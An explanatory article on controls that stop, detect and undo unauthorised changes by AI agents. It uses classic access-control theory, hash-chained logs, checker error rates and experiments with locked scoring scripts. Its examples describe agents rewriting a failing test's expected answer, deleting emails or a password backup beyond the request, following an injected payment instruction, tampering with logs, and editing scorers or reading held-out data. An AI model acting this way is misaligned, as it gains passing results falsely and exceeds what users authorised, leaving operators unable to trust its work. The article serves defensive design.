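# Detecting and blocking unauthorised changes by AI agents, and using the attempts to improve controls

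## What an unauthorised modification is, and the controls against it

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files and call other services, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. People give agents this access because most useful work on a computer changes something, such as a file, a database or a server's settings. The same access lets an agent make changes that nobody authorised. Any such change is an *unauthorised modification*, whatever the reason for it. The controls that stop, find or undo these changes come partly from ordinary computer security and partly from newer work on agents.

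Suppose a programmer has a small program that converts dates from one format to another, and one of its tests fails. A test runs the program on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. The programmer asks an AI agent to "make the tests pass" and leaves it unsupervised. The agent tries two repairs that don't work, then opens the test file and changes the expected answer to match the program's wrong output. Every test now passes, but the program still has the same fault.

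Each step in that session was a *tool call*, an action the agent submits for execution. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a request to another service. The *harness*, the ordinary code around the model, carries out the proposal and returns the outcome, and the model proposes its next step until it has finished its turn. The harness also gives the model its tools and records its results (and, in an experiment, scores them). Because the model never touches a file directly, a control can intervene after the model proposes an action and before the harness runs it. Many harnesses also run commands inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach. A sandbox could have kept the agent away from the rest of the programmer's laptop, but it would not have protected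 the test file if that file sat in the same folder as the code that needed fixing.

### A working definition

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, published in May, give a definition precise enough for a program to apply. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Let Σ be the state of the environment, which includes files, running processes and network connections. An operation *op* is overeager when:

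op ∉ A, and either Δwrite(op) ≠ ∅ or Δread(op) ∩ R ≠ ∅

Here Δwrite is whatever the operation changes in Σ, Δread is whatever it reads, and R is a list of sensitive locations fixed in advance, such as login keys and the history of typed commands. In words, the operation lies outside the authorised set, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. Reads are on the list because a stolen password can do damage later even if no file changes today. For modifications only the write half matters: **an operation is an unauthorised modification if it is not in A and it changes the state of the environment.**

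The edit to the date test clearly changed the state. It was also outside A, because the programmer wanted the test to check the repair, and editing the test defeats the request. This second judgement is harder because it depends on what the request implied. The request never mentioned the test file, and a very literal reader could say that editing it was one way to comply. If the programmer had written "the expected answer in the third test is wrong, please correct it", the same edit would have been inside A.

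Qu and colleagues give the example of a vague request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup that holds the only copy of the production passwords. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products in the example tidied the folder but deleted the backup along with the trash.

The formula does not include intent, so the definition applies equally whether an agent misread the request or followed an instruction planted in a web page, and whether it announces the edit or conceals it. This makes measurement much easier, since comparing files before and after a run is simpler than working out what a model was trying to do. However, somebody has to write A down first, and Qu and colleagues accept that their method only works where people can list the boundaries before the run starts.

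Other researchers draw the boundary slightly differently, which changes the counts. Ji and colleagues write two lists for each task, one of the objects the agent should change and one of everything that must stay untouched. This lets them distinguish an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a code repository from one that picks the right branch but uses a far broader command than the job needs. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the permitted targets and labels a call out of scope if it names any target missing from the list. Its out-of-scope total includes three calls that the formula above would not count because they changed nothing: one dry run and two attempts to restart services that did not exist.

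The formula also leaves out what Qu and colleagues call "unrealized intent". If a control stops the edit to the date test, the file stays the same and the definition does not apply. That is reasonable for measuring damage but too narrow for learning from near misses. The word *attempt* covers any unauthorised modification that an agent proposes or starts, whether or not something blocks it.

### What the system permits, what the user authorised and what the user wanted

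People often confuse what the system permits, what the user authorised and what the user would have wanted. Accounts, file permissions and network rules determine what the system permits. The *authorisation scope* is the set of objects and operations that the user or operator has allowed for the task. What the user would have wanted is broader and vaguer than either, and the user may not have thought about it until something goes wrong.

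*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where an agent's access allows an action that its user has not authorised. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails were only promotions, and Emily might well have deleted them herself, but she had asked for suggestions, so the decision was still hers. The paper also points out that an agent may be able to delete every file in a workspace without having permission to do so.

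To test for this, they write an "authorization contract" for each task, with the instruction, the criteria for finishing it and the actions that fall outside it. They judge completion and scope separately. In one case, the user lets the agent read a forum to diagnose a programming error. The agent completes the task by finding the correct fix, but it breaks the contract by also posting sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

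This would be too strict if A did not include implicit authorisation. People delegate partly so that they don't have to spell everything out, and an assistant that asks before every trivial step is not very useful. But implicit authorisation most naturally covers the steps that a task needs, and making a list of deletable emails doesn't require deleting any.

A change can also be unauthorised when someone asked for it, if that person had no authority to order it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, but the insider is outside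 the privileged IT group and has no authority to order the deletion.

The hardest cases are those where the user wanted a limit but never stated it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and an automated checker approves. When the researchers add a sentence restricting the job to the user's own files, the checker blocks the same deletion. The benchmark's answer key labels the deletion unauthorised even without that sentence. Most colleagues would probably agree, but they would be relying on a norm about other people's property rather than on anything in the request.

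Anthropic settles such doubts conservatively in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated checker has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and it is not enough for the action to relate to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the checker should block the call, because the job might belong to someone else. Sometimes the agent will have picked the right job, and the user will have to step in unnecessarily.

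### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

ISO 27002, an international standard for information security, sorts controls by when they act. As the assessment firm Schellman summarises it, preventive controls act before a threat occurs, detective controls when it occurs, and corrective controls afterwards. For agents, the relevant moment is when a tool call runs.

**Preventive controls** act before that moment. Access limits work without examining individual calls. For example, the operator can make the test folder read-only, or give the agent an account that cannot write to the production database. With approval, a *permission checker* (a person or program) examines each proposed call and either lets it run or returns a block notice to the agent. The six agencies recommend forbidding agents from changing their own privileges. They also warn against checking permissions only once, when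 the system starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without going through a checker. Anthropic chose this to avoid slowing down routine coding, and relies on programmers to review the edits later using version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of each file. The edit to the date test would therefore have gone through unchecked, and would have been caught only if somebody read the changes.

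**Detective controls**, such as logs, reviews and integrity checks, act during or after the call. A simple integrity check computes a short fingerprint of each file before and after a run, since any change to the file changes the fingerprint. Qu and colleagues do this in their experiments. They also record the agent's own stream of events, because they found that a log of shell commands systematically misses file reads and edits made with built-in tools, which many agents have and which don't go through the shell. If the agent used such a tool on the date test, the shell log would show nothing unusual.

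*Assay* (2026), which describes a system for keeping evidence about AI-written code, includes a test much like the opening example. A scripted worker breaks a program, substitutes a placeholder for the test that would reveal the fault, and runs the remaining tests, which pass. A careless reviewer accepts the work. The system rejects it because fewer tests ran than in the earlier accepted evidence and no human had approved the removal. All 12 scenarios in this experiment ended as the design intended, although the designers wrote both the tricks and the defences. Counting tests would miss the date example, where the agent rewrote a test and the number stayed the same, but fingerprints of the test files would reveal the change.

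**Corrective controls** act after a person or program finds a problem. They restore the earlier state, take away access, or change the design so that it can't happen again. The agencies suggest rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Similarly, Claude Code's harness stops the model and hands over to a human after three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session.

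Restoring the date test takes seconds if version control has a copy, but other changes are much harder to undo. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Cases like this are a good reason to put prevention first, which GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) urges US federal managers to do for controls in general.

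### Blocked, found later or never found

An attempt can end in three ways, and each leaves different evidence. If a control blocks it, nothing changes, and the only trace may be in the control's own records. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, a gate in front of a simulated service blocked one agent's attempt seven times. Only the gate's log contains the attempt, because the requests never reached the service. An operator who kept only the service's log would conclude that nothing had happened.

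If the change goes through and someone finds it later, they can compare the old state with the new one, but people will have relied on the altered version in the meantime. The programmer in the example might ship the date program that afternoon and learn about the test a month later from a customer's complaint.

Unauthorised changes that nobody finds cannot be counted, so experimenters use *controlled environments*, where they decide in advance what the agent may change. They can then compare the final state with an answer key and find every unauthorised change that the key covers. A live system has no answer key, so the number of known unauthorised modifications there is a minimum. The number of blocked calls is not a substitute for this count, because some of those calls were legitimate, and seven refusals may be one attempt repeated or seven separate attempts.

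### Miss rate and false-block rate

A permission checker can fail by letting through an action it should have stopped or by stopping one it should have let through. Yang and colleagues define a rate for each. For every action i, let yᵢ be 1 if the action is out of scope and 0 if the user authorised it. Let ŷᵢ be 1 if the checker blocks the action and 0 if it allows it. Then:

Miss rate = Σ yᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

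False-block rate = Σ (1 − yᵢ)ŷᵢ / Σ (1 − yᵢ)

The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that the checker allows, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks.

Suppose an agent submits ten actions, of which eight are authorised and two are out of scope. Three different checkers might do as follows:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate | Correct decisions |
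|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one error of each kind | 1 of 2 | 1 of 8 | 50% | 12.5% | 8 of 10 |
| Allows everything | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 100% | 0% | 8 of 10 |
| Blocks everything | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 | 0% | 100% | 2 of 10 |

The first two checkers are equally accurate, but one of them provides no control. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, particularly when out-of-scope actions are rare. A checker can also achieve a zero miss rate by blocking everything, or a zero false-block rate by allowing everything, so a miss rate means little without the false-block rate.

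The rates also depend on how actions are classified and which ones are counted. Anthropic reports a false-negative rate and a false-positive rate, which have the same form but divide actions into dangerous and benign ones. Deleting Emily's promotions was out of scope but did no damage, so it would raise the miss rate but might not affect the false-negative rate. Neither rate counts actions that never reach the checker. If edits inside the project folder skip the check, as they do in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent could rewrite the date test every day without changing the checker's miss rate.

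## What computer security theory says about permissions, logs and rare alerts

In the 1970s and 1980s, security researchers developed most of the controls that operators now apply to agents. They were designing for shared computers, so they had to assume that someone with a valid account might try to make unauthorised changes. An operator who gives an agent an account is in much the same position. The researchers' theory explains well what a permission system must guarantee and how to protect a log from the party whose actions it records. It is less helpful when permissions are broad and instructions are vague, as they usually are with agents.

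### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and no system on the market could reliably keep them apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, called the *reference monitor*. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, this single mechanism should compare the attempt with a list of what the user may do. One way to write the list is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the date-conversion example, the cell in the agent's row and the test file's column would contain "read" and "execute" but not "write".

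The mechanism has to be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can give themselves any permission. It must also run on every access. If some programs bypass it, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security system and need the same scrutiny. And it has to be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

Agent products can fail these requirements in ordinary ways. An agent that can edit its own permission settings can tamper with the monitor. A checker that examines shell commands but ignores the built-in file editor doesn't run on every access. If the checker is a language model, nobody can test it completely, so it may stop many bad calls but can't provide the guarantee Anderson had in mind.

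Anderson used the requirements to explain why the Honeywell 635, with its GCOS III operating system, was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and the supervisor did most of its work with the confinement off, so the check did not run on every access. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to test completely.

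The panel also doubted that break-in exercises could show a system to be safe. Testers can find flaws, but repairing those flaws doesn't show that there are no others, and if the testers find nothing, the system's security remains unknown. The same applies to using agents' attempts to improve controls. Each successful attempt reveals a hole that needs closing, but a month without one is weak evidence that no holes remain.

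### Least privilege and safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information and unauthorised denial of use. By "unauthorised" they meant contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, and they noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. Unauthorised modification therefore includes an agent with a valid account editing the wrong file.

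Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles to make flaws rarer and less serious. The best known is *least privilege*, the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. It limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. An agent that repairs the date program needs to write to the source folder and to read and run the tests, but it doesn't need the production database password, even if the programmer's account has it.

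*Complete mediation* is a stricter form of Anderson's "every access" requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted it to apply during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. They were sceptical of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, for much the same reason that the six cyber security agencies are today.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that people are more likely to notice mistakes. If an operator forgets to permit something legitimate, the system blocks it and somebody soon complains. In a system that allows everything except what a rule forbids, an operator can forget to forbid something dangerous, and normal use may never reveal the gap.

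There is now evidence that lists of forbidden commands do leave such gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 such lists that people had published in their GitHub projects. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers ran the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. A security team might write better lists, but it would still have to think of every dangerous command in advance.

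*Separation of privilege* requires two keys for a sensitive operation, held by different people or programs, so that one accident or deception isn't enough to authorise it. For an agent, one key could be its request to change a production server and the other a human's approval. This only works if the agent can't give the approval itself. If it runs in a session where the human has already logged in with approval rights, it can approve its own request.

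*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) turns least privilege into a record that software can check before each action. The record lists who granted the authority, who holds it, which targets and operations it covers, when it expires, and how to handle an action it doesn't cover. Web pages and tool outputs can never grant authority. A single step may have less authority than the whole task but never more. An action that the record doesn't cover triggers a stricter response than routine approval, such as a question to the user, an inspection or a block.

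On a benchmark with 91 malicious tasks, this guard reduced the share of successful attacks from 36.3% to 5.5% for agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another benchmark, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of 50 harmless tasks under the guard, compared with 52% and 42% under two rival defences. The researchers accept that coarse rules still block some legitimate work. The attacks tested came from content that an adversary had planted, so the results don't show how well the guard would stop an agent that exceeds its scope on an ordinary request.

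### Biba's integrity rules

Early military security models were about secrecy. They let a person read documents at or below their own clearance and write only at or above it, so that secrets could not flow downwards. Kenneth Biba, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), was concerned with improper changes instead, and his strict integrity policy turns the rules upside down. Each subject *s* (a user or program) and each object *o* (such as a file) has an integrity level *il*, which is higher the more people can rely on it. Then:

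*s* may read *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*)

*s* may modify *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*)

Under this rule, a subject may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or modify anything more trustworthy than itself. Suppose an operator gives a scoring script a high trust level and an agent a low one, because the agent makes mistakes and reads web pages that anyone could have written. The agent may read the script but not edit it. It may also run the script. MITRE counts execution as a kind of reading, since a program gets its instructions by reading them.

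This is nearly what the operator wants, but it leaves no way to get a trustworthy score. If the agent runs the script under its own account, the score is low-integrity data that the agent could have altered. If a high-integrity process runs the script instead, the strict rules forbid that process from reading the agent's work, so it has nothing to score.

Biba also described a more flexible *low-water mark* policy, in which a subject may read anything, but reading something less trustworthy than itself lowers its level to match. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, similarly recommends that an agent not automatically keep its authority to write after reading untrusted content in the same session. The drawback is that a coding agent may have to read a stranger's bug report, and would then need fresh permission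 to fix the bug.

Biba's report separates direct threats from indirect ones. Editing the scoring script is a direct threat, but changing a helper file that the script loads is an indirect one that can have the same effect, so locking only the script is not enough. In the report, integrity means only that a system sticks to a defined standard of behaviour, so protecting an answer key does not correct any wrong answers in it.

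### Clark and Wilson's rules, applied to a scoring script

David Clark and David Wilson based their security model on accounting. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they pointed out that a business normally protects its ledger by deciding who may carry out a particular transaction, rather than who may write to the ledger. For example, a clerk can run a transfer program that takes money from one account and adds the same amount to another, but cannot change a balance in any other way.

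Clark and Wilson call the data that need protection *constrained data items*. Only approved programs, called *transformation procedures*, may change them. Other data, such as what a customer types in, are unconstrained. An *integrity verification procedure* checks that the constrained items are in a valid state. *Commercial Security* explains the reasoning behind such checks with the example of a stock list. The list represents real goods, so somebody can count the goods and compare the result with the list. The last element is *separation of duty*, which divides a sensitive job among several people so that nobody can complete a fraud alone.

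This solves the problem that Biba's strict rules create for a scorer, because an approved procedure may accept untrustworthy input as long as it handles that input safely. Suppose an agent has to make a translation program more accurate. A script compares the program's translations with an answer key and reports a percentage. The agent must run the script many times a day and must never edit it. The operator could set this up as follows:

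1. The operator sorts the data. The script, the answer key, the table of scores and the log are constrained data items. The translations are unconstrained, because the agent could put anything in them.
2. A maintainer writes two transformation procedures. "Run-score" applies the current script to a set of translations and adds a line to the table of scores. "Update-scorer" installs a new script or answer key. No other program has permission to write to the constrained items.
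3. A reviewer certifies both procedures. For run-score, this means checking that it either gives a correct score or rejects the input, whatever the agent submits. The translation program should run in a separate sandbox and hand over only its text, since otherwise the agent's code would run with the scorer's permissions.
4. The system stores a list of who may run which procedure on which data. It pairs the agent with run-score, which only reads the script and the key, and the maintainer with update-scorer. No entry pairs the agent with update-scorer.
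5. The operating system gives the agent its own account, so that it can't pass for the maintainer.
6. Each procedure adds an entry to the log with enough detail for someone to reconstruct what it did.
7. Every night, a verification procedure compares the script and the answer key with the approved versions. It also scores an old set of translations again and checks that the result is the same, which is the equivalent of counting the stock.
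8. The operator separates the duties. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, a person who can certify a procedure may not run it, so the reviewer can't install a new script and the maintainer can't approve the procedure that installs it. The agent can do neither.

If the agent tries to edit the script, the operating system blocks the edit and can record the attempt. If the script contains an error, the agent can report it and the maintainer can decide what to do. Experimenters have since compared how agents behave with locked and unlocked scoring code, so there is experimental evidence, as well as theory, on the value of such a lock.

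The rules protect the scorer, but they can't ensure that the agent does the task as intended. An agent that knew the expected translations could copy them into its own program, which it is allowed to edit, and run-score would record a perfect result. The operator can make this harder by hiding the answer key from the agent, which is possible because run-score reads the key on the agent's behalf.

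### Where agents strain the theory

Anderson wanted to limit each program to what its user may do. That limit is usually far too wide for an agent. Emily asked her agent which emails she could delete, but she has permission to delete every message in her inbox, so a perfect reference monitor enforcing her permissions would let the agent delete them all. Ordinary programs raise the same problem in principle, but people can examine their code before giving them access. An agent chooses its actions while it runs, and text it reads can change those choices.

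Surapani and colleagues connect this with an old security problem, the *confused deputy*, in which a program with wide authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service accepts the request because the credentials are valid, and it cannot detect that the instruction came from an email and not from the user.

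Requests in ordinary language also don't give the monitor a usable list of permitted actions. "Triage these tickets" states a goal, but doesn't specify which tickets the agent may close, whom it may contact or when its authority ends. Common access tokens don't supply these details either. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to use your account" screens, can carry a permission to read files, but an ordinary permission doesn't identify the task or the files it needs. Permissions can also remain valid after their purpose has ended, so a call that was proper early in a job may be improper later.

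Some researchers have built systems in which a language model translates the request into a precise list. But the translation may be ambiguous, and someone who can manipulate the request may get a broader list than the user intended. According to Surapani and colleagues, nobody has yet found a general way to express the scope of an ordinary-language task so that a server can check the scope without trusting the model that wrote it.

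A check close to the model can use the conversation and the user's request, but the agent may reach a tool by a route that avoids it. A check at the file system or database is much harder to avoid, but it often has little more than an account name and an operation to work with. For example, the file system can refuse every write to a test folder without any information about the task, but it can't determine whether a particular batch of experiment files belongs to the user who asked for a clean-up. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several points, which seems sensible, although their design combines other people's work and they did not test it.

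*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as an untrusted user of an operating system. The harness corresponds to the kernel, the core program that controls access to the machine, and tools correspond to system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. An operating system should stay secure even when a user is careless or hostile, and on this view a harness should stay secure even when the model makes bad decisions.

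Researchers tested four open-source assistants, OpenClaw and three similar systems, against 16 attacks. Each test began from the same clean copy of a virtual machine, and a monitor in the machine's kernel recorded what happened, so the results did not depend on the assistant's account. OpenClaw was vulnerable to every attack, and each of the other three was vulnerable to at least one. Attackers could change the configuration of two assistants and overwrite the core code of one. In all four, the code that controls file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages, which is a poor basis for a tamper-proof monitor.

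These results don't carry over directly to coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues left out because such agents' environments and tools are under tighter control. They also counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials. They found that a properly configured sandbox blocked the attacks it was meant to block, so the old techniques still work when people apply them thoroughly.

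*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system with the separation that those assistants lacked. Omega has three privilege levels that the hardware enforces. Agents run at the lowest level, and the software that checks their actions runs above them, so an agent can't rewrite the rules that apply to it.

The rules may still be wrong. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy. None of the access-control papers dealt with agents that take out-of-scope actions when given harmless requests. This is a significant omission because permissions often allow what an overeager agent does.

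### File hashes and hash-chained logs

Permissions can fail, so operators also need to find out what changed. A *hash function*, such as SHA-256, turns data of any size into a short string called a hash, and an integrity check compares a file's current hash with an earlier one. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is strong evidence that the file is the same. But the check doesn't identify who made a change, and it misses changes that someone reversed before the next check.

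A log can fill in those details if the agent can't rewrite it. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of relying on records of tampering, because a clever attacker can undo those stored inside the system. This is still a problem in practice, as Pirch and colleagues showed by tampering with the logs of three of their four assistants.

A *hash-chained log* makes tampering easier to detect by including the previous hash in each new one:

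h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the *i*th log entry, h_i is the hash stored beside it, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the harness records four actions in the date-conversion job:

| i | Entry e_i | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the date program | h_1 = H(h_0, e_1) |
| 2 | Agent edits the date program | h_2 = H(h_1, e_2) |
| 3 | Agent edits the test file | h_3 = H(h_2, e_3) |
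| 4 | Agent runs the tests, and all pass | h_4 = H(h_3, e_4) |

Someone who wants to hide the edit to the test file could alter this log in several ways. An auditor checks the log by recomputing each hash from the start.

| Alteration | Visible from the log alone? | Visible with a safe copy of h_4? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword e_3 and leave the hashes alone | Yes: the recomputed hash no longer equals h_3 | Yes |
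| Delete e_3 and h_3 | Yes: H(h_2, e_4) does not equal h_4 | Yes |
| Swap e_2 and e_3 | Yes: the mismatch starts at h_2 | Yes |
| Delete e_3 and e_4 with their hashes | No: the two remaining entries are consistent | Yes |
| Reword e_3, then recompute h_3 and h_4 | No: the whole chain is consistent | Yes |
| Leave e_3 out from the beginning | No | No |

The hash function is public, so an agent that can write to the log can reword an entry and recalculate every hash after it. The forged chain will be consistent, but its last hash will differ from the original h_4. This is why the newest hash must be somewhere the agent can't write, such as a separate machine. One hash is enough to protect the whole history, because h_4 depends on h_3, which depends on h_2, and so on.

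The harness should promptly send each new hash to the safe copy, because if that copy stops at h_2, the agent can still rewrite the third and fourth entries without detection. A mismatch shows that the log has been altered, but the operator needs a second copy of the log to recover the original entries.

Hashing the log doesn't help if the edit to the test file is never recorded. The harness, not the agent, should therefore write a log entry for every tool call, which extends complete mediation from permissions to records.

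### What an agent log needs to record

An ordinary server log might show that the programmer's account changed a file at 3.14 pm. That isn't enough to decide whether the change was authorised, because it leaves out the request. Surapani and colleagues list the information that connects an action to the person who asked for it, including the instruction, the authority in force, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the decision of the permission check. With file hashes added, a log entry for the edit to the date test could look like this:

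| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, session and entry number | 3.14 pm, session 20, entry 3 |
| Person who made the request, and each agent that handled it | The programmer; one coding agent |
| Request and authorisation scope at that moment | "Make the tests pass"; may write to the source folder |
| Tool, target and exact input | File editor; the test file; the new expected answer |
| Decision and the rule behind it | Allowed, because the file is in the project folder |
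| Outcome, with the file's hash before and after | Edit completed; the two hashes differ |
| Content that led to the call | The error message from the failed test |

From this entry, a reviewer could see that the scope, which covers only the source folder, conflicts with the rule that allowed the edit, without guessing why the agent acted as it did. The log also needs entries for blocked calls. Pirch and colleagues add events that may not look like file changes, such as installing a new skill, using a password or updating the agent's long-term memory.

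A log this detailed will contain private data, so the operator has to restrict who can read it and remove what investigators don't need. Many organisations, though, record too little. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has turned much of this theory into numbered requirements in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies that many other organisations also use. CM-5, "Access Restrictions for Change", requires an organisation to define, approve and enforce limits on who can change a system. SI-7, on integrity checking, requires it to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, and to decide what to do when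 they find one. AU-9 protects audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. An optional addition to AU-9 stores the records on a physically separate system, which is also a good place for the newest hash. AC-25 is Anderson's reference monitor, with the same three requirements.

In August 2025, NIST proposed adapted sets of these controls for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. According to Surapani and colleagues, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence observed in a concept paper that companies did not design their audit systems for agents that delegate work to one another. The center called for logs that the agents can't tamper with.

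### Why most alerts can be false

Most of a checker's alerts can be wrong even if it makes few mistakes. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a computer that produces a million audit records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. A detector that catches all 20 and falsely flags only one in 100,000 harmless records will still raise about ten false alarms a day, so about a third of its alerts will be wrong.

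Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let O mean that a call is out of scope and B that the checker blocks it. The probability that a blocked call really was out of scope is:

P(O | B) = P(B | O) P(O) / [P(B | O) P(O) + P(B | not O) P(not O)]

P(B | O) is one minus the miss rate, and P(B | not O) is the false-block rate. P(O) is the *base rate*, the share of all calls that are out of scope.

Take a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, which are the error rates that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's auto mode. Assume that agents make one million calls and that 100 of them are out of scope. **The figure of 100 is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement.** The checker blocks 83 of the 100 and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 authorised calls, or about 4,000. Of roughly 4,080 blocked calls, only 83 were out of scope:

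P(O | B) = (0.83 × 0.0001) / (0.83 × 0.0001 + 0.004 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.02

So about one block in 49 is correct. Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Out-of-scope calls per million (assumed) | Miss rate | False-block rate | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.4% | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |
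| 100 | 17% | 0.01% | 83 | 100 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 17% | 0.4% | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

Catching every out-of-scope call barely raises the share of alerts that are real violations. Reducing false blocks raises it far more. So does a higher rate of violations among all calls, which is one reason a checker's alerts may be much more reliable on a test set full of violations than in everyday use.

The checker is still useful because it stops 83 out-of-scope calls that would otherwise have gone through. A false block may do very little harm if the agent finds another permitted way to do the job. But if a person has to spend two minutes examining every alert, 4,080 alerts would take 136 hours. Out-of-scope calls probably cluster in particular sessions, so reviewing whole sessions could be quicker than reviewing one call at a time.

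The base rate also matters for improving controls. In the worked case, a team that treated every block as an attempt would count about 40 times as many attempts as there were. If it then redesigned its permissions around those blocks, it would mostly be responding to the checker's false alarms.

A fixed lock on a file that no task requires the agent to change, such as the scoring script, avoids most of this problem. Hardly any authorised writes exist for the lock to refuse by mistake, so nearly every refusal is a real attempt, however rare attempts are. The exceptions would be accidents, such as a formatting tool trying to tidy every file in the project, which a reviewer can usually recognise from the log.

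## Experiments on what agents change when files are open and when they are locked

Researchers have tested locks on scoring scripts by giving agents the same tasks with the scoring files unlocked and locked. The locks worked, but only on what they covered. It is less clear how often agents attempt unauthorised changes, because the results depend on the task, the wording of the instructions and which actions the researchers recorded.

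### A scoring script in the agent's own folder

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents to improve a machine-learning model that was scored by a script in the agent's own folder. The three tasks were classifying credit risks, recognising objects in small photographs, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. An agent could raise the score honestly by building a better model, or cheat by editing the scoring script or training the model on the *held-out data*, the examples reserved for the final test.

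Each run, or episode, had four steps:

1. The harness copied the code and data into a fresh folder.
2. The agent proposed edits, and the harness applied them.
3. The harness trained and scored the model. It also logged each file that the code read or wrote, which script was responsible, and whether the file contained training or held-out data.
4. The harness compared the scoring script's hash with the original, and the reported score with a second score from a reference script.

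The researchers repeated this under four sets of access rules. To test the rules themselves, they used a scripted attacker that always tried both to alter the score and to read the held-out data. It ran 120 times under each set of rules with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both:

| Access rules | Script that produces the score | Held-out data during training | Altering the score succeeded | Reading held-out data succeeded |
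|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | The agent's copy | Readable | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | A clean copy outside the folder | Readable | 0% | 100% |
| Data locked | The agent's copy | Not readable | 100% | 0% |
| Both locked | A clean copy outside the folder | Not readable | 0% | 0% |

Each defence blocked one route and left the other fully open, so an operator needs both defences. The perfect percentages are less impressive than they look because a fixed script does much the same thing every time.

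"Locked" here means that the agent can still edit the script in its folder, but the harness uses a clean copy instead. This protects the score, as Clark and Wilson's rules would, but not the file. If other people rely on the same script, the operator also needs a write lock.

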